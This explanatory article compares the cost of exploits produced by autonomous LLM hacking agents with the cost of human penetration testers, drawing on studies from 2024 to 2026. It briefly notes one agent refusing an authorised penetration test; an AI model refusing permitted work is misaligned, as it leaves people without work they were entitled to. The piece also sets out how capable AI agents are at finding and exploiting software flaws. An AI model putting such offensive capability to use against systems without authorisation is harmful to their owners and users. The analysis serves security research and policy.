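# What an exploit costs: AI hacking agents compared with human penetration testers

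## How the 2024 estimates were calculated

In 2024 Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), and his co-authors published three papers on AI systems that break into websites and other software without human help. Each paper included a short cost estimate. The estimates ranged from about $9 to $24 for a successful AI attack and from $25 to $80 for a human expert. Later writers have used these figures to argue that AI makes hacking cheap enough to run at scale.

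The human in the comparison is a security analyst or a penetration tester, someone clients pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses they find. The AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser and a terminal, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Both try to produce an exploit, a working way to use a software flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend. Many known flaws have a number and a short description in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, where each entry is called a CVE. A publicly known flaw is a one-day vulnerability on any system whose owner has not yet installed the fix. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the people who run or maintain the software do not know about. Companies such as OpenAI charge for their models by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word,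 and the rate is higher for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads.

Kang's group used the same formula in all three papers:

cost per exploit = average cost of a run ÷ overall success rate

A run is one attempt by the agent at one target. The overall success rate, also called pass at 1, is the share of all runs that succeed. Dividing the cost of a run by this rate gives the average cost of an exploit, including the failed runs. If a run costs $4 and one run in four succeeds, the attacker pays for four runs on average to get one exploit, so the exploit costs $16.

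The papers' headline figures use a different measure, pass at 5, which is the share of targets on which at least one of five runs succeeds. This measure is useful because an attacker needs only one success. But it cannot be used on its own to estimate the cost of an exploit, because it counts a flaw exploited in all five paid runs the same as a flaw exploited in only one.

### Three studies

For the first estimate, published in February 2024 in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues set up working websites with 15 flaws of graded difficulty in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Their best agent ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. It had a browser, a terminal, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web hacking, and its instructions encouraged it to be creative and to change strategy when stuck. Nobody told it which flaw to look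 for. Each flaw came with a goal, such as stealing private user data, and a run failed if it did not reach the goal within ten minutes.

The group ran the agent five times on each of 15 flaws, for 75 runs in total. The agent exploited 11 flaws at least once, a pass at 5 of 73.3%, and succeeded in 42.7% of all runs. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open-source models exploited none. The group measured token use in five runs, which cost an average of $4.189 each. Dividing that by the 42.7% success rate gives $9.81 per successful exploit. They estimated that a human analyst would cost about $80, roughly eight times as much, based on an assumed hourly wage and their own estimate of the time needed.

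The group's second paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024), dealt with real software. The team collected 14 flaws from the CVE list and one from an academic paper, choosing only flaws in open-source software and only those they could reproduce. More than half were rated "high" or "critical" in severity, and 11 of the 15 became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent consisted of 91 lines of code, and this time it could read the CVE description of the flaw it was supposed to exploit.

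The GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts, a pass at 5 of 87%, and succeeded in 40% of all runs. GPT-3.5, the open-source models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none. Of the two flaws GPT-4 failed to exploit, one was in a web application the agent could not navigate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English. Without the CVE descriptions, pass at 5 fell to 7%, or one flaw in 15, although the agent still identified the right flaw in a third of cases.

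The second paper has the most detailed cost calculation of the three. An average run cost $3.52: $3.47 for 347,000 input tokens at $10 per million, and five cents for 1,700 output tokens at $30 per million. Input tokens made up nearly all of the cost because the agent's tools returned full web pages and terminal logs, and OpenAI charged for all of that text. At a 40% success rate, the cost per exploit was $8.80. The human estimate was $25, or 2.8 times as much.

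The single agent's success rate fell to 7% without a description of the flaw, which left open whether a better-organised agent could find and exploit flaws it knew nothing about. In June 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues replaced the single agent with a team in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. A planner explores the website and decides what to attack, a manager assigns the work, and six other agents carry it out, most of them specialists in one type of attack. To simulate zero-days, the group withheld the descriptions and used only flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. They also removed irrelevant code from web pages before the agents read them, to reduce input tokens.

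The figures in this third study differ between versions. The 2024 text reports a pass at 5 of 53% on 15 flaws, though its tables list only 14, and an overall success rate of 33.3%. Its cost section nevertheless uses a rate of 18%. At $4.39 per run, that gives $24.39 per exploit, whereas 33.3% would have given about $13. The version that appeared at a conference in March 2026, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), reports 14 flaws, a pass at 5 of 42% and an overall rate of 18%. This removes the contradiction and leaves the cost per exploit unchanged. Both versions estimate the human cost at $75.

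| Study | Flaws | Pass at 5 | Overall success rate | Cost of a run | Cost per exploit | Human estimate | Human ÷ agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, websites | 15 | 73.3% | 42.7% | $4.19 | $9.81 | $80 | 8 |
| Fang and colleagues, one-day flaws | 15 | 87% | 40% | $3.52 | $8.80 | $25 | 2.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, zero-day flaws | 14 | 42% | 18% | $4.39 | $24.40 | $75 | 3.1 |

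The cost of a run barely changes from one row to the next, so the zero-day exploit is nearly three times as expensive as the one-day exploit mainly because the team failed more often. Zhu and colleagues also tried their system with two open-source models that were much cheaper to run, at $0.30 and $1.41. Neither exploited anything in any run, so the formula can't be used to calculate a cost per exploit for them. OpenAI's o3, a newer model designed for step-by-step reasoning, did not help either. Its overall success rate was 16%, partly because it kept copying commands from the reference documents without adapting them to the site it was attacking.

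The cost in the formula can vary much more than the success rate. *AutoPT* (2024), by a different research team, reports a similar calculation using GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The overall success rate was 41%, almost the same as in the UIUC website study, but the cost was 2.4 cents per website. The flaws and the agent design were also different, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the model and its price alone. Still, it shows that a dollar figure from early 2024 means little without the model and price list used to calculate it.

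### What counts as one exploit

Dividing by the overall success rate treats every successful run as a separate exploit. In the website study, the agent exploited two of the easiest flaws in all five attempts, which accounts for 10 of the 32 successes. An attacker who has already got into a site gains little by getting in four more times. An alternative is to divide the total cost of all runs by the number of distinct flaws exploited. None of the three papers does this, but they publish the numbers needed to calculate it.

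In the one-day study, 75 runs at $3.52 each cost $264. That is about $20 for each of the 13 distinct flaws instead of $8.80, compared with $25 for a human. In the website study, 75 runs cost $314, or about $29 for each of the 11 flaws, compared with $80 for a human. For the teams, 70 runs (five at each of 14 flaws) would cost $307. A pass at 5 of 42% means they exploited about six flaws, so each would cost roughly $51, compared with $75 for a human. The agent is still cheaper in all three cases, but by factors of about 1.2, 2.8 and 1.5.

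These second figures overstate the agent's cost, since a sensible attacker would stop at the first success and not pay for the remaining runs. The website paper gives a success rate for each flaw, which is enough to estimate that attacker's costs. Someone who tried each of the 15 flaws up to five times, moving on after a success, would expect to pay for about 42 runs and exploit about ten flaws, at around $18 per exploited flaw. Almost half of those runs would go to four flaws that the agent never exploited.

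The right denominator depends on what the attacker wants. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, from the security company Irregular, defends cost per success as the measure for attackers who can choose among many systems, retry without consequence and accept only occasional success. If an attacker scans thousands of sites that share the same easy flaw, each successful run is a new victim, and $9.81 may even be too high. The average is of very little use to someone who wants to get into one particular company.

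The rates per flaw make that plain. Dividing $4.189 by each one gives the following prices for the website study:

| Successful runs out of five | Number of flaws | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | $4 |
| 4 | 3 | $5 |
| 3 | 1 | $7 |
| 2 | 2 | $10 |
| 1 | 3 | $21 |
| 0 | 4 | none at any price |

Only two of the 15 flaws cost close to the published average to exploit. Six cost $7 or less, and seven either cost about $21 or were never exploited. Five runs per flaw is a small sample. The flaws in the bottom row might have been exploited with more runs, and the $21 figure in the row above is based on only one successful run per flaw.

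The one-day study allows a similar comparison between an agent given the CVE description and one without it. The group did not publish a separate cost for the runs without the description, but those runs took slightly fewer steps on average (21.3 against 24.3), so they probably cost about the same or a little less. Seventy-five such runs would have cost about $250 and exploited one flaw. That is ten times the human estimate of $25, but the comparison is unfair to the agent because the $25 excludes the labour of finding an undisclosed flaw.

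An agent costs less per exploit than a human only if its success rate is above the break-even rate, which is the cost of a run divided by the human's cost. That rate is about 5% for the websites, about 6% for the zero-day teams, and 14% for the one-day flaws. Success rates in other tests at the time were not far from 14%. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), a later collection of real flaws in web applications, the best agent framework exploited at most 13%. At $3.52 a run, a 13% success rate would mean $27 per exploit, slightly more than the UIUC human cost. The tasks were different, and models have improved a great deal since, but the 40% success rate clearly depended on those 15 flaws as much as on GPT-4.

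The cost per exploit still depends on the choice of denominator. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026), on an agent that attacks packages of JavaScript code, gives two costs per exploit from one experiment. The first, $0.084, is the average spend on packages that the agent exploited. The second, $0.050, is the total spend divided by the number of valid exploits, and one package can contain several.

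### How rough the figures are

The weakest number in the three papers is probably the $4.189. It is an average over five runs, and Fang and colleagues do not say which flaws those runs attacked or how many succeeded. These omissions matter because costs vary widely between runs, at least with newer agents. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on penetration-testing tasks, reports the costs of solved and failed tasks separately. With GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex agent, a solved task cost $0.15 on average and a failed one $0.505. With GPT-5.5, the averages were $0.435 and $3.474. Failed tasks cost more because the agent keeps working when it hasn't found a way in.

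The 2024 data show signs of the same pattern. In the one-day study, the two flaws that GPT-4 never exploited took 38 and 36 steps per run, while the other 13 took 22 on average. If failed runs also cost more in the website study, the average cost from five runs would be too low when they happened to go well and too high when they went badly. The prices per flaw in the table above would also change, to less than $4 for the easy flaws and more than $21 for the hard ones. The ten-minute limit on each run reduced this effect by capping the cost of a failed run.

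The one-day paper is on firmer ground here, since the group counted tokens across its runs and published the averages.

In the website paper, Kang's group call their estimates "rough approximations" meant mainly to "provide intuition for the overall costs", and they note that a full analysis would require knowledge of how criminal hacking organisations work internally. In the one-day paper, they say their estimates, especially for human labour, are "only meant to highlight trends in costs". In the zero-day paper, they say they are not trying to capture "the end-to-end cost of complete, real-world hacking tasks".

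Taken at face value, the three calculations support a modest conclusion, that an AI agent is about three to eight times cheaper than a human. The eight comes from the study with five priced runs. For zero-days, Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the human's cost was "higher, but not dramatically higher than using an AI agent". In the 2026 version they replaced that phrase with the ratio, 3.1, although their estimates of $24 for the agent and $75 for the human had not changed.

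Later accounts dropped much of this caution. In the university's news item *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, Adams (2024) wrote that the agents work "more quickly and cheaply" than humans but gave no figure. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) puts the cost of one-day exploits at "a few dollars each time", which is closer to the price of a run than to the price of a success. On IBM's website, Gregory wrote in *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities* that the model succeeded "87% of the time", but it succeeded in 40% of its runs. The 53% in the headline of New Atlas' *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate* is a pass at 5 rate that the researchers have since lowered to 42%.

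*PentestChain* (2026), a paper on low-cost automated penetration testing, contains the error that affects the price most. It puts the 87% success rate next to $3.52 per run and describes that as roughly 2.8 times cheaper than human labour. But the 2.8 comes from the $8.80 figure, which includes the failed runs. A reader who divided $3.52 by 87% would get about $4 per exploit, less than half of what Fang and colleagues calculated.

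## What the agent's price buys and what it leaves out

The $8.80 per exploit in the one-day study does not show how much of the attack the agent worked out for itself. Security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argued in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that the agent probably relied on exploits other people had already published.

The agent could search the web. Rohlf searched too and found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long, and each had a link in the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs. If he is right, $8.80 is the price of finding a known exploit and adapting it to a target. Writing a new one could cost much more.

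Fang and colleagues stressed that most of the flaws were too recent for GPT-4 to have seen them in training, but an agent with a search engine doesn't need to remember an exploit. In a small, informal test, Rohlf also gave GPT-4 a CVE description without web access. It failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. But the weaker models ran in the same framework and still failed, so access to a search engine wasn't enough. Fang's group published neither its code nor the agent's logs, so outsiders can't tell how often the agent found a ready-made exploit.

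One flaw tested in two of the group's studies suggests how much outside information helped. A ticket reservation system called alf.io exposed a secret key at a particular web address. The one-day agent, which had the flaw's description and web search, exploited it at least once in five attempts. The later team of agents had neither and failed because nothing on the website mentioned the address. The main difficulty was knowing the address, since Rohlf thought the exploit itself amounted to a single web request.

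Rohlf also complained that the group had tested only 15 flaws, when researchers report thousands of CVEs a year. The group had chosen the flaws partly because they were reproducible, and he suspected that this selection made the results misleading. He objected to the secrecy too, as did Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, who told the technology news site The Stack that the paper "shows no real evidence". The Stack messaged the lead author and got no answer.

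The papers explain the secrecy. In the website study, Fang and colleagues wrote that security researchers commonly describe a method without releasing the code, and that the risks of full publication outweighed the benefits. For the one-day study, OpenAI had asked them not to publish their prompts. They offered to share the withheld details with researchers on request. Rohlf thought publication wouldn't endanger anyone, because the attacks were simple and defenders should assume that criminals already have similar tools.

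### What ordinary tools can do

In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), an earlier review of the website study, Rohlf also pointed out that the group had not compared its agent with the free and commercial programs that already find and exploit many of the same flaws by trial and error. One of them, sqlmap, automates SQL injection, an attack that gets a website to run the attacker's database commands. Without a comparison to such tools, nobody knows how many of the $9.81 exploits a free program could have produced for almost nothing.

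The one-day study included two scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, but the group couldn't run them on several of the flaws. In the team study, Fang and colleagues explained that sqlmap was incompatible with OpenAI's ten-minute limit on each run. The group finally gave its agents sqlmap in *CVE-Bench*, and it made a large difference. Database access accounted for 68% of the agent team's successful exploits when the agents had no description of the flaw, and 30% when they had one. In one attack, sqlmap located the weak point, but the supervising agent then told its specialists to continue by hand. They failed 12 times before going back to sqlmap, which extracted the data. Sqlmap, which is free, did the hard part of that attack, while the money spent on tokens paid for deciding where to use it and for some wasted effort.

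The website study also tested the agent outside the sandbox, on about 50 real websites that the group chose because they looked old and poorly maintained. The agent found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. At $4.19 a run, even a single run per site would have cost about $209.

### Harder tests from the same group

The team study answers the web search objection most directly, because Fang and colleagues checked by hand that the agents did not look up the flaws. Each exploit in that study cost about $24, but the flaws and the agent design also differed, so lookup can't explain the whole price gap between the two studies.

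CVE-Bench addresses the objection about the sample. The group collected 40 critical flaws in free, open-source web applications, all published within about six weeks in May and June 2024. In an April 2025 talk on *CVE-Bench*, Kang said the date range was meant to avoid sampling bias. He contrasted a success rate of up to 60% for his lab's earlier team of agents with about 10% on the new benchmark, both without descriptions of the flaws. The 60% is higher than the rate in either version of the team paper. The group discarded about half of its candidates because the software was unavailable or needed special resources, so the sample still favours reproducible flaws.

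Runs had become cheaper by then. With GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, the two better agents cost $0.80 and $1.70 per run without a description of the flaw. Five runs at each of 40 flaws would therefore cost $160 to $340. The agents exploited four or five flaws at most, so each distinct flaw exploited would cost roughly $32 to $85. The 2024 team's comparable figure was $51, so the lower success rate offset much of the saving on tokens.

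That success rate is now badly out of date. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists a 90% score for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on a subset of 34 of the 40 tasks and without access to source code. But these flaws had been public for well over a year by then, so a newer model's training data may have included them.

### When there is no exploit to copy

A model can remember a published exploit even with web search turned off. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes tests of a model that Anthropic had decided not to release generally. When the researchers asked it to exploit a set of known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore put more weight on flaws that nobody had found before.

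A benchmark from September 2026 measures how much a public exploit helps. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents 45 tasks based on known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels, with web search disabled. Each task asked for a building block of an exploit, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. The agents always had a description of the flaw and its patch. In half the runs they also had a proof of concept, which is code that triggers the flaw without necessarily giving an attacker control.

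The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 15 tasks without the proof-of-concept code and 31 with it. Across all 11 combinations of agent and model, successes rose from 37 to 113 out of 495 when the code was provided. If runs cost about the same with and without the code, having it cuts the price of a success by roughly half for the best agent and by two-thirds on average. This supports Rohlf's argument that a price based on flaws with public exploits will be too low for flaws without them. But the best agent's 15 successes without the code also show that agents could do much more than retrieve existing exploits.

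In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), Sean Heelan tested agents on a flaw that had no public exploit. His own AI agent had found the flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different protections and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

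Heelan allowed 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5 and was enough for most scenarios. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50, but he puts the true cost nearer $150 because he was running four agents in parallel. He also notes that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit developers usually do.

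Harder targets cost far more. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reports Anthropic's tests on 21 Windows kernel flaws. (N-day is another name for a one-day vulnerability.) The agents had no internet access, and the flaws dated from after the models' training data ended, so the agents could not look up or recall an exploit. They had what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, including Microsoft's advisory and the software before and after the fix. Each model tried each flaw three times.

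Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws, for about $2,200 in total, or roughly $120 per crash. It also built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. These cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. None of Anthropic's other models built one. The post does not specify whether the $15,700 includes failed attempts. If the figure excludes them, each exploit cost more.

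### From a few dollars to thousands

| Study | Target | What the agent started with | Result | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, one-day flaws | Mostly web applications | Description and web search | Exploit | $8.80 |
| Fang and colleagues, zero-day flaws | Web applications | No description | Exploit | $24 |
| Heelan | QuickJS | Source code and a new flaw | Exploit | About $30 a run, nearer $150 for the hardest |
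| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel | Patch and advisory, no source code | Crash | About $120 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel | Patch and advisory, no source code | Full control | About $2,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Linux kernel | Source code and a known flaw | Full control | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 (two examples) |

The two Windows rows give the clearest comparison because they cover the same flaws and the same model. Full control cost about 16 times as much as a crash. A crash shows that the attacker can reach the flaw. To take control, the agent also has to get around Windows' defences, often by combining several steps that must all work.

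Source code probably matters too, although no study here isolates its effect. Without source code, an agent has to reconstruct the program's logic from compiled files that lack most of the original names and structure. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, the best agent solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks without a proof of concept but only one of 20 Windows tasks. They warn against attributing this gap to the operating systems, because the two sets of tasks also differed in tools, goals and limits on the agent.

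The price of an exploit depends partly on how often the model succeeds, so a model with cheap tokens can easily be the more expensive choice if it almost always fails. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, in a test version without some of the browser's usual defences. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

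### The cost of the search

All of these prices are misleading when they cover only the attempt that worked. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

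The $20,000 also bought several dozen other findings, so the average cost is perhaps $500 per finding or less, though the crash was the most serious. Someone who wanted a flaw that serious in OpenBSD would have to budget something like $20,000, while someone who could use any of the findings would pay a few hundred dollars for each. The flaw would cost $50 only if the buyer already knew which run would find it.

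A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs and found a 16-year-old flaw along with several others. Carlini and colleagues doubted that an attacker could easily turn the old flaw into a working exploit, so the total isn't a price per exploit.

The two Linux prices in the table also involve some hindsight. Mythos Preview picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. Carlini and colleagues then chose two of the successes to write up. Including failed attempts would at most double the average price per successful exploit, if failures cost the same as successes. This correction is much smaller than the one for OpenBSD because the agent already knew where the Linux flaws were.

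### How fast the price is falling

In their 2024 team study, Fang and colleagues predicted that an agent as capable as GPT-4 would become three to six times cheaper within one to two years. They based this on earlier price cuts for less capable models. If they were right, their $24 exploit would cost $4 to $8 by mid-2026.

Token prices fell at least that fast. The group paid about $10 per million tokens in the 2024 one-day study and about $2.70 in CVE-Bench, published in March 2025. Heelan's runs in January 2026 cost about $1 per million. But he let each run use up to 30 million tokens, about 86 times the average in the one-day study. A run that reached that limit cost more than eight times as much as the one-day study's average run, even though the price per token had fallen about tenfold, because newer agents can work productively for much longer.

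The cost fell faster in a test on one fixed task. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* (2026) reports the cost of using generally available models to look for a critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Early in the year, the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for about $4. The cost therefore fell roughly tenfold in two months, much faster than the UIUC forecast. However, the forecast held the agent's ability constant, while Xint's figures reflect both cheaper tokens and better models.

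Xint sells automated security testing, and its series covers a single flaw that the company already knew about. The $4 covers only finding the flaw. Exploiting it would cost extra, and the Windows results suggest that exploitation can be the more expensive step.

### Costs outside the token bill

None of these prices includes the labour of building the agent. The 91-line program in the one-day study probably took little. The team study needed more, including five or six documents that the researchers collected by hand for each specialist agent. An attacker does this work once, so it matters much less for someone who attacks a thousand systems than for someone who attacks one.

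Test systems also take time to build. Setting up the vulnerable software and reproducing the exploit for CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 hours per flaw. At the $50 an hour that the UIUC papers assume for an expert, that work would cost $250 to $1,200 per flaw, compared with about $1 or $2 for each agent run against the finished target. An attacker would not need to write a reference exploit first, and one who attacks a live website directly needs no test system. But an attacker who wants to develop an exploit offline, as Heelan and Anthropic's researchers did, needs a working copy of the target.

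A person or a program also has to check the results. In the one-day and team studies, the researchers judged every run by hand. Heelan automated the check, because a program can easily test whether an exploit has done something that should be impossible. Automatic checks also work well for many memory errors, but less well for flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. Anthropic hired security professionals to review reports before sending them to software maintainers. That expense falls more on defenders, who need accurate reports, than on attackers, who mainly need to know that the exploit works.

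Finally, several tests gave the agent access that a real attacker would have to obtain. In the team study, the agents received a working login for at least one of the websites. The Windows exploits started from an ordinary user account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also leave out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, so their $2,000 pays for one component of an attack.

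## What the human side of the comparison costs

The UIUC comparison bases the agent's cost on measured token use, but its human cost is an assumed salary multiplied by a guess at the time needed. In the website study, Fang and colleagues assumed a cybersecurity analyst earns $100,000 a year, or about $50 an hour. After trying several of the attacks themselves, they estimated that an analyst would need 20 minutes to check a site for a flaw. They allowed five attempts, for a total of 100 minutes, or $83, which they rounded to $80.

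The later papers kept the same hourly wage but changed the time allowed for the human. Fang and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per one-day flaw, which comes to $25. For zero-days, Zhu and colleagues allowed an hour and a half to explore a website, which comes to $75. Kang's group did not time professional testers in any of the three studies, and allowed for failed attempts by the agent but not by the human.

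### Five tries or one

The number of human attempts counted affects the comparison more than the wage does. If the website study had counted one attempt, as the one-day study did, the human would have cost about $17, or 1.7 times the agent's $9.81 instead of eight times. If the one-day study had counted five attempts, the human would have cost $125, or 14 times as much as the agent.

The website paper doesn't explain the five attempts, but they are defensible. Nobody told the agent which flaw to look for, and an analyst in the same position might have to check for several kinds, whereas the one-day analyst has a description and can go straight to the flaw. The 90 minutes in the zero-day study, where the human also has no description, fits this explanation.

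The assumption that the hypothetical analyst always succeeds is harder to defend, since the agent never exploited four of the 15 website flaws. If a human try failed as often as an agent run, one 20-minute try at each website would cost $39 per success, four times the agent's price. A one-day exploit would cost $62.50, seven times the agent's price. The one-day study would then have the larger gap between human and agent costs, although it has the smaller one in the published figures.

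The security vendor FireCompass cites a test in which a tester with more than 20 years' experience had 40 hours for 104 web challenges and solved 85% of them. If the tester used all 40 hours, each solved challenge took about 27 minutes, including time spent on failures. This is a second-hand account of one unusually experienced person, but it suggests that the estimated 20 to 30 minutes was a sensible guess for exercises of this kind.

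Even so, a small error in the estimates could overturn the one-day result. The agent's $8.80 would pay for about 11 minutes of human work at $50 an hour. An expert might well finish in that time if a public exploit of a few lines already exists.

### Salaries and billed rates

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) uses a similar wage, a "conservative" $45 an hour, for experts who draw diagrams of possible attack routes. Employers pay more than the salary, however. Strobes, another security vendor, puts US penetration testers' base pay at $103,000 to $154,000 in 2026 and their full cost with benefits at roughly $130,000 to $215,000. The full cost works out to $65 to $108 an hour over 2,000 working hours.

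Clients who hire an outside firm pay more again. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, give a typical range of $100 to $300 an hour. Applying that range to the UIUC time estimates widens the gap considerably:

| Human task | At $50 an hour | At $100 to $300 an hour | Billed cost ÷ agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, one try | $17 | $33 to $100 | 3 to 10 |
| Website, five tries | $83 | $167 to $500 | 17 to 51 |
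| One-day flaw | $25 | $50 to $150 | 6 to 17 |
| Zero-day flaw | $75 | $150 to $450 | 6 to 18 |

The right rate depends on who is buying. A consultancy's bill covers management, insurance, time between clients and profit. A company that sold tests by AI agents would have similar expenses on top of its token bill, so comparing the token bill alone with a consultant's invoice makes the agent look cheaper than it would be. The comparison is fairer for a client with the staff to run an agent itself. The billed rate is mostly irrelevant to an attacker.

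### Ten professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, by Lin, Jones and colleagues, provides the best evidence on human performance. It directly compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines and were in use during the test. The paper came out in December 2025 and later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

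Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to sub-agents and a separate module that tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted towards its score. Entrants earned points for the severity and technical difficulty of their findings, and earned fewer points for a flaw they confirmed but did not exploit.

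One version of ARTEMIS, which combined several companies' models, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings (82%) were valid. A cheaper version using only GPT-5 came seventh, ahead of five professionals, with six valid findings out of 11. Existing agents did worse. OpenAI's Codex, also running GPT-5, beat two professionals, and Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task.

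The second-place version cost $944, or $59 an hour, and the seventh-place version cost $291, or $18 an hour. Lin and colleagues compare these rates with about $60 an hour for a professional tester, based on an average US salary of $125,034 from the job site Indeed. The second-place version therefore cost almost as much per hour as a salaried tester. The paper's abstract gives the second place and the $18 rate close together, so a reader could easily mistake $18 for the second-place version's rate.

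An hourly rate is also not a price per exploit. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once. If it had done the same work with twice as many in half the time, its hourly rate would have doubled and each finding would have cost the same. What the buyer needs to know is how much the hours produced, and the paper's counts allow a rough calculation:

| Tester | Valid findings | Total cost | Cost per valid finding |
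|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | $944 | $105 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | $291 | $49 |
| Ten professionals at $60 an hour | 69 | $6,000 | $87 |
| Ten professionals at their actual fee | 69 | $20,000 | $290 |

The third row assumes that each professional worked ten hours. At a salaried rate, the professionals' findings cost less than those of the second-place agent and more than those of the cheaper one. The comparison slightly overstates ARTEMIS's cost, because its bill includes six hours that earned no points. If spending was steady, its two versions cost $66 and $30 per valid finding over the ten scored hours. At the $2,000 fee, or $200 an hour, both versions were clearly cheaper than the professionals.

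A finding is a looser unit than an exploit, since valid findings ranged from default administrator passwords to a directory listing that anyone could read. Five of the second-place agent's nine findings were rated critical, compared with two of the cheaper agent's six. The second-place agent cost about $189 per critical finding and the cheaper one about $146, a much smaller difference than the one between their hourly rates.

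The study measured both the human testers' performance and their fee, but the $60 an hour was an average salary that nobody in the study worked for. The sample was too small for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a job that usually takes one to two weeks.

### Mistakes that cost someone time

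Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 69 were valid. ARTEMIS was less reliable. In one case it reported a successful login with a default password because the server had returned a success code, but the site had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. Somebody has to check such reports, and the $291 and $944 don't include the cost of that labour or of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

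ARTEMIS missed a more serious flaw because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access page. ARTEMIS reached the same page but struggled to operate it, reported some minor configuration faults and moved on. In later trials it found the flaw only when the researchers gave it fairly detailed hints.

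ARTEMIS's reliance on text helped it once, when both versions broke into an old server whose management page modern browsers refused to load. None of the professionals found that flaw. An average cost per finding doesn't account for this difference in what each side can find. A client who replaced the professionals with ARTEMIS would have saved money on some flaws but missed one that most of the professionals caught.

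### Challenges with a known answer

Costs look far lower when the agent has a clear target. Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz built ten web challenges based on real breaches, including breaches at an airline and a bank. Each contained a secret string that proved the attacker had got in. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine. Including failed runs, six cost less than $1 per success and three between $1 and $10.

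When the researchers gave the agents the whole domain instead of a specific site, the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 but stayed below about $10. The agents no longer solved all nine. They jumped between sites and often abandoned promising leads.

An experienced penetration tester had solved all the challenges beforehand to make sure they were fair. Irregular reports neither the tester's time nor the pay, so the study has no human cost to compare with. It does list bug bounties of $2,000 to $27,500 for eight of the cases, which are rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Comparing a $1 exploit with a $27,500 bounty would be misleading, because a bounty reflects what the report is worth to the company, and the person who earned it may have spent weeks on searches that paid nothing.

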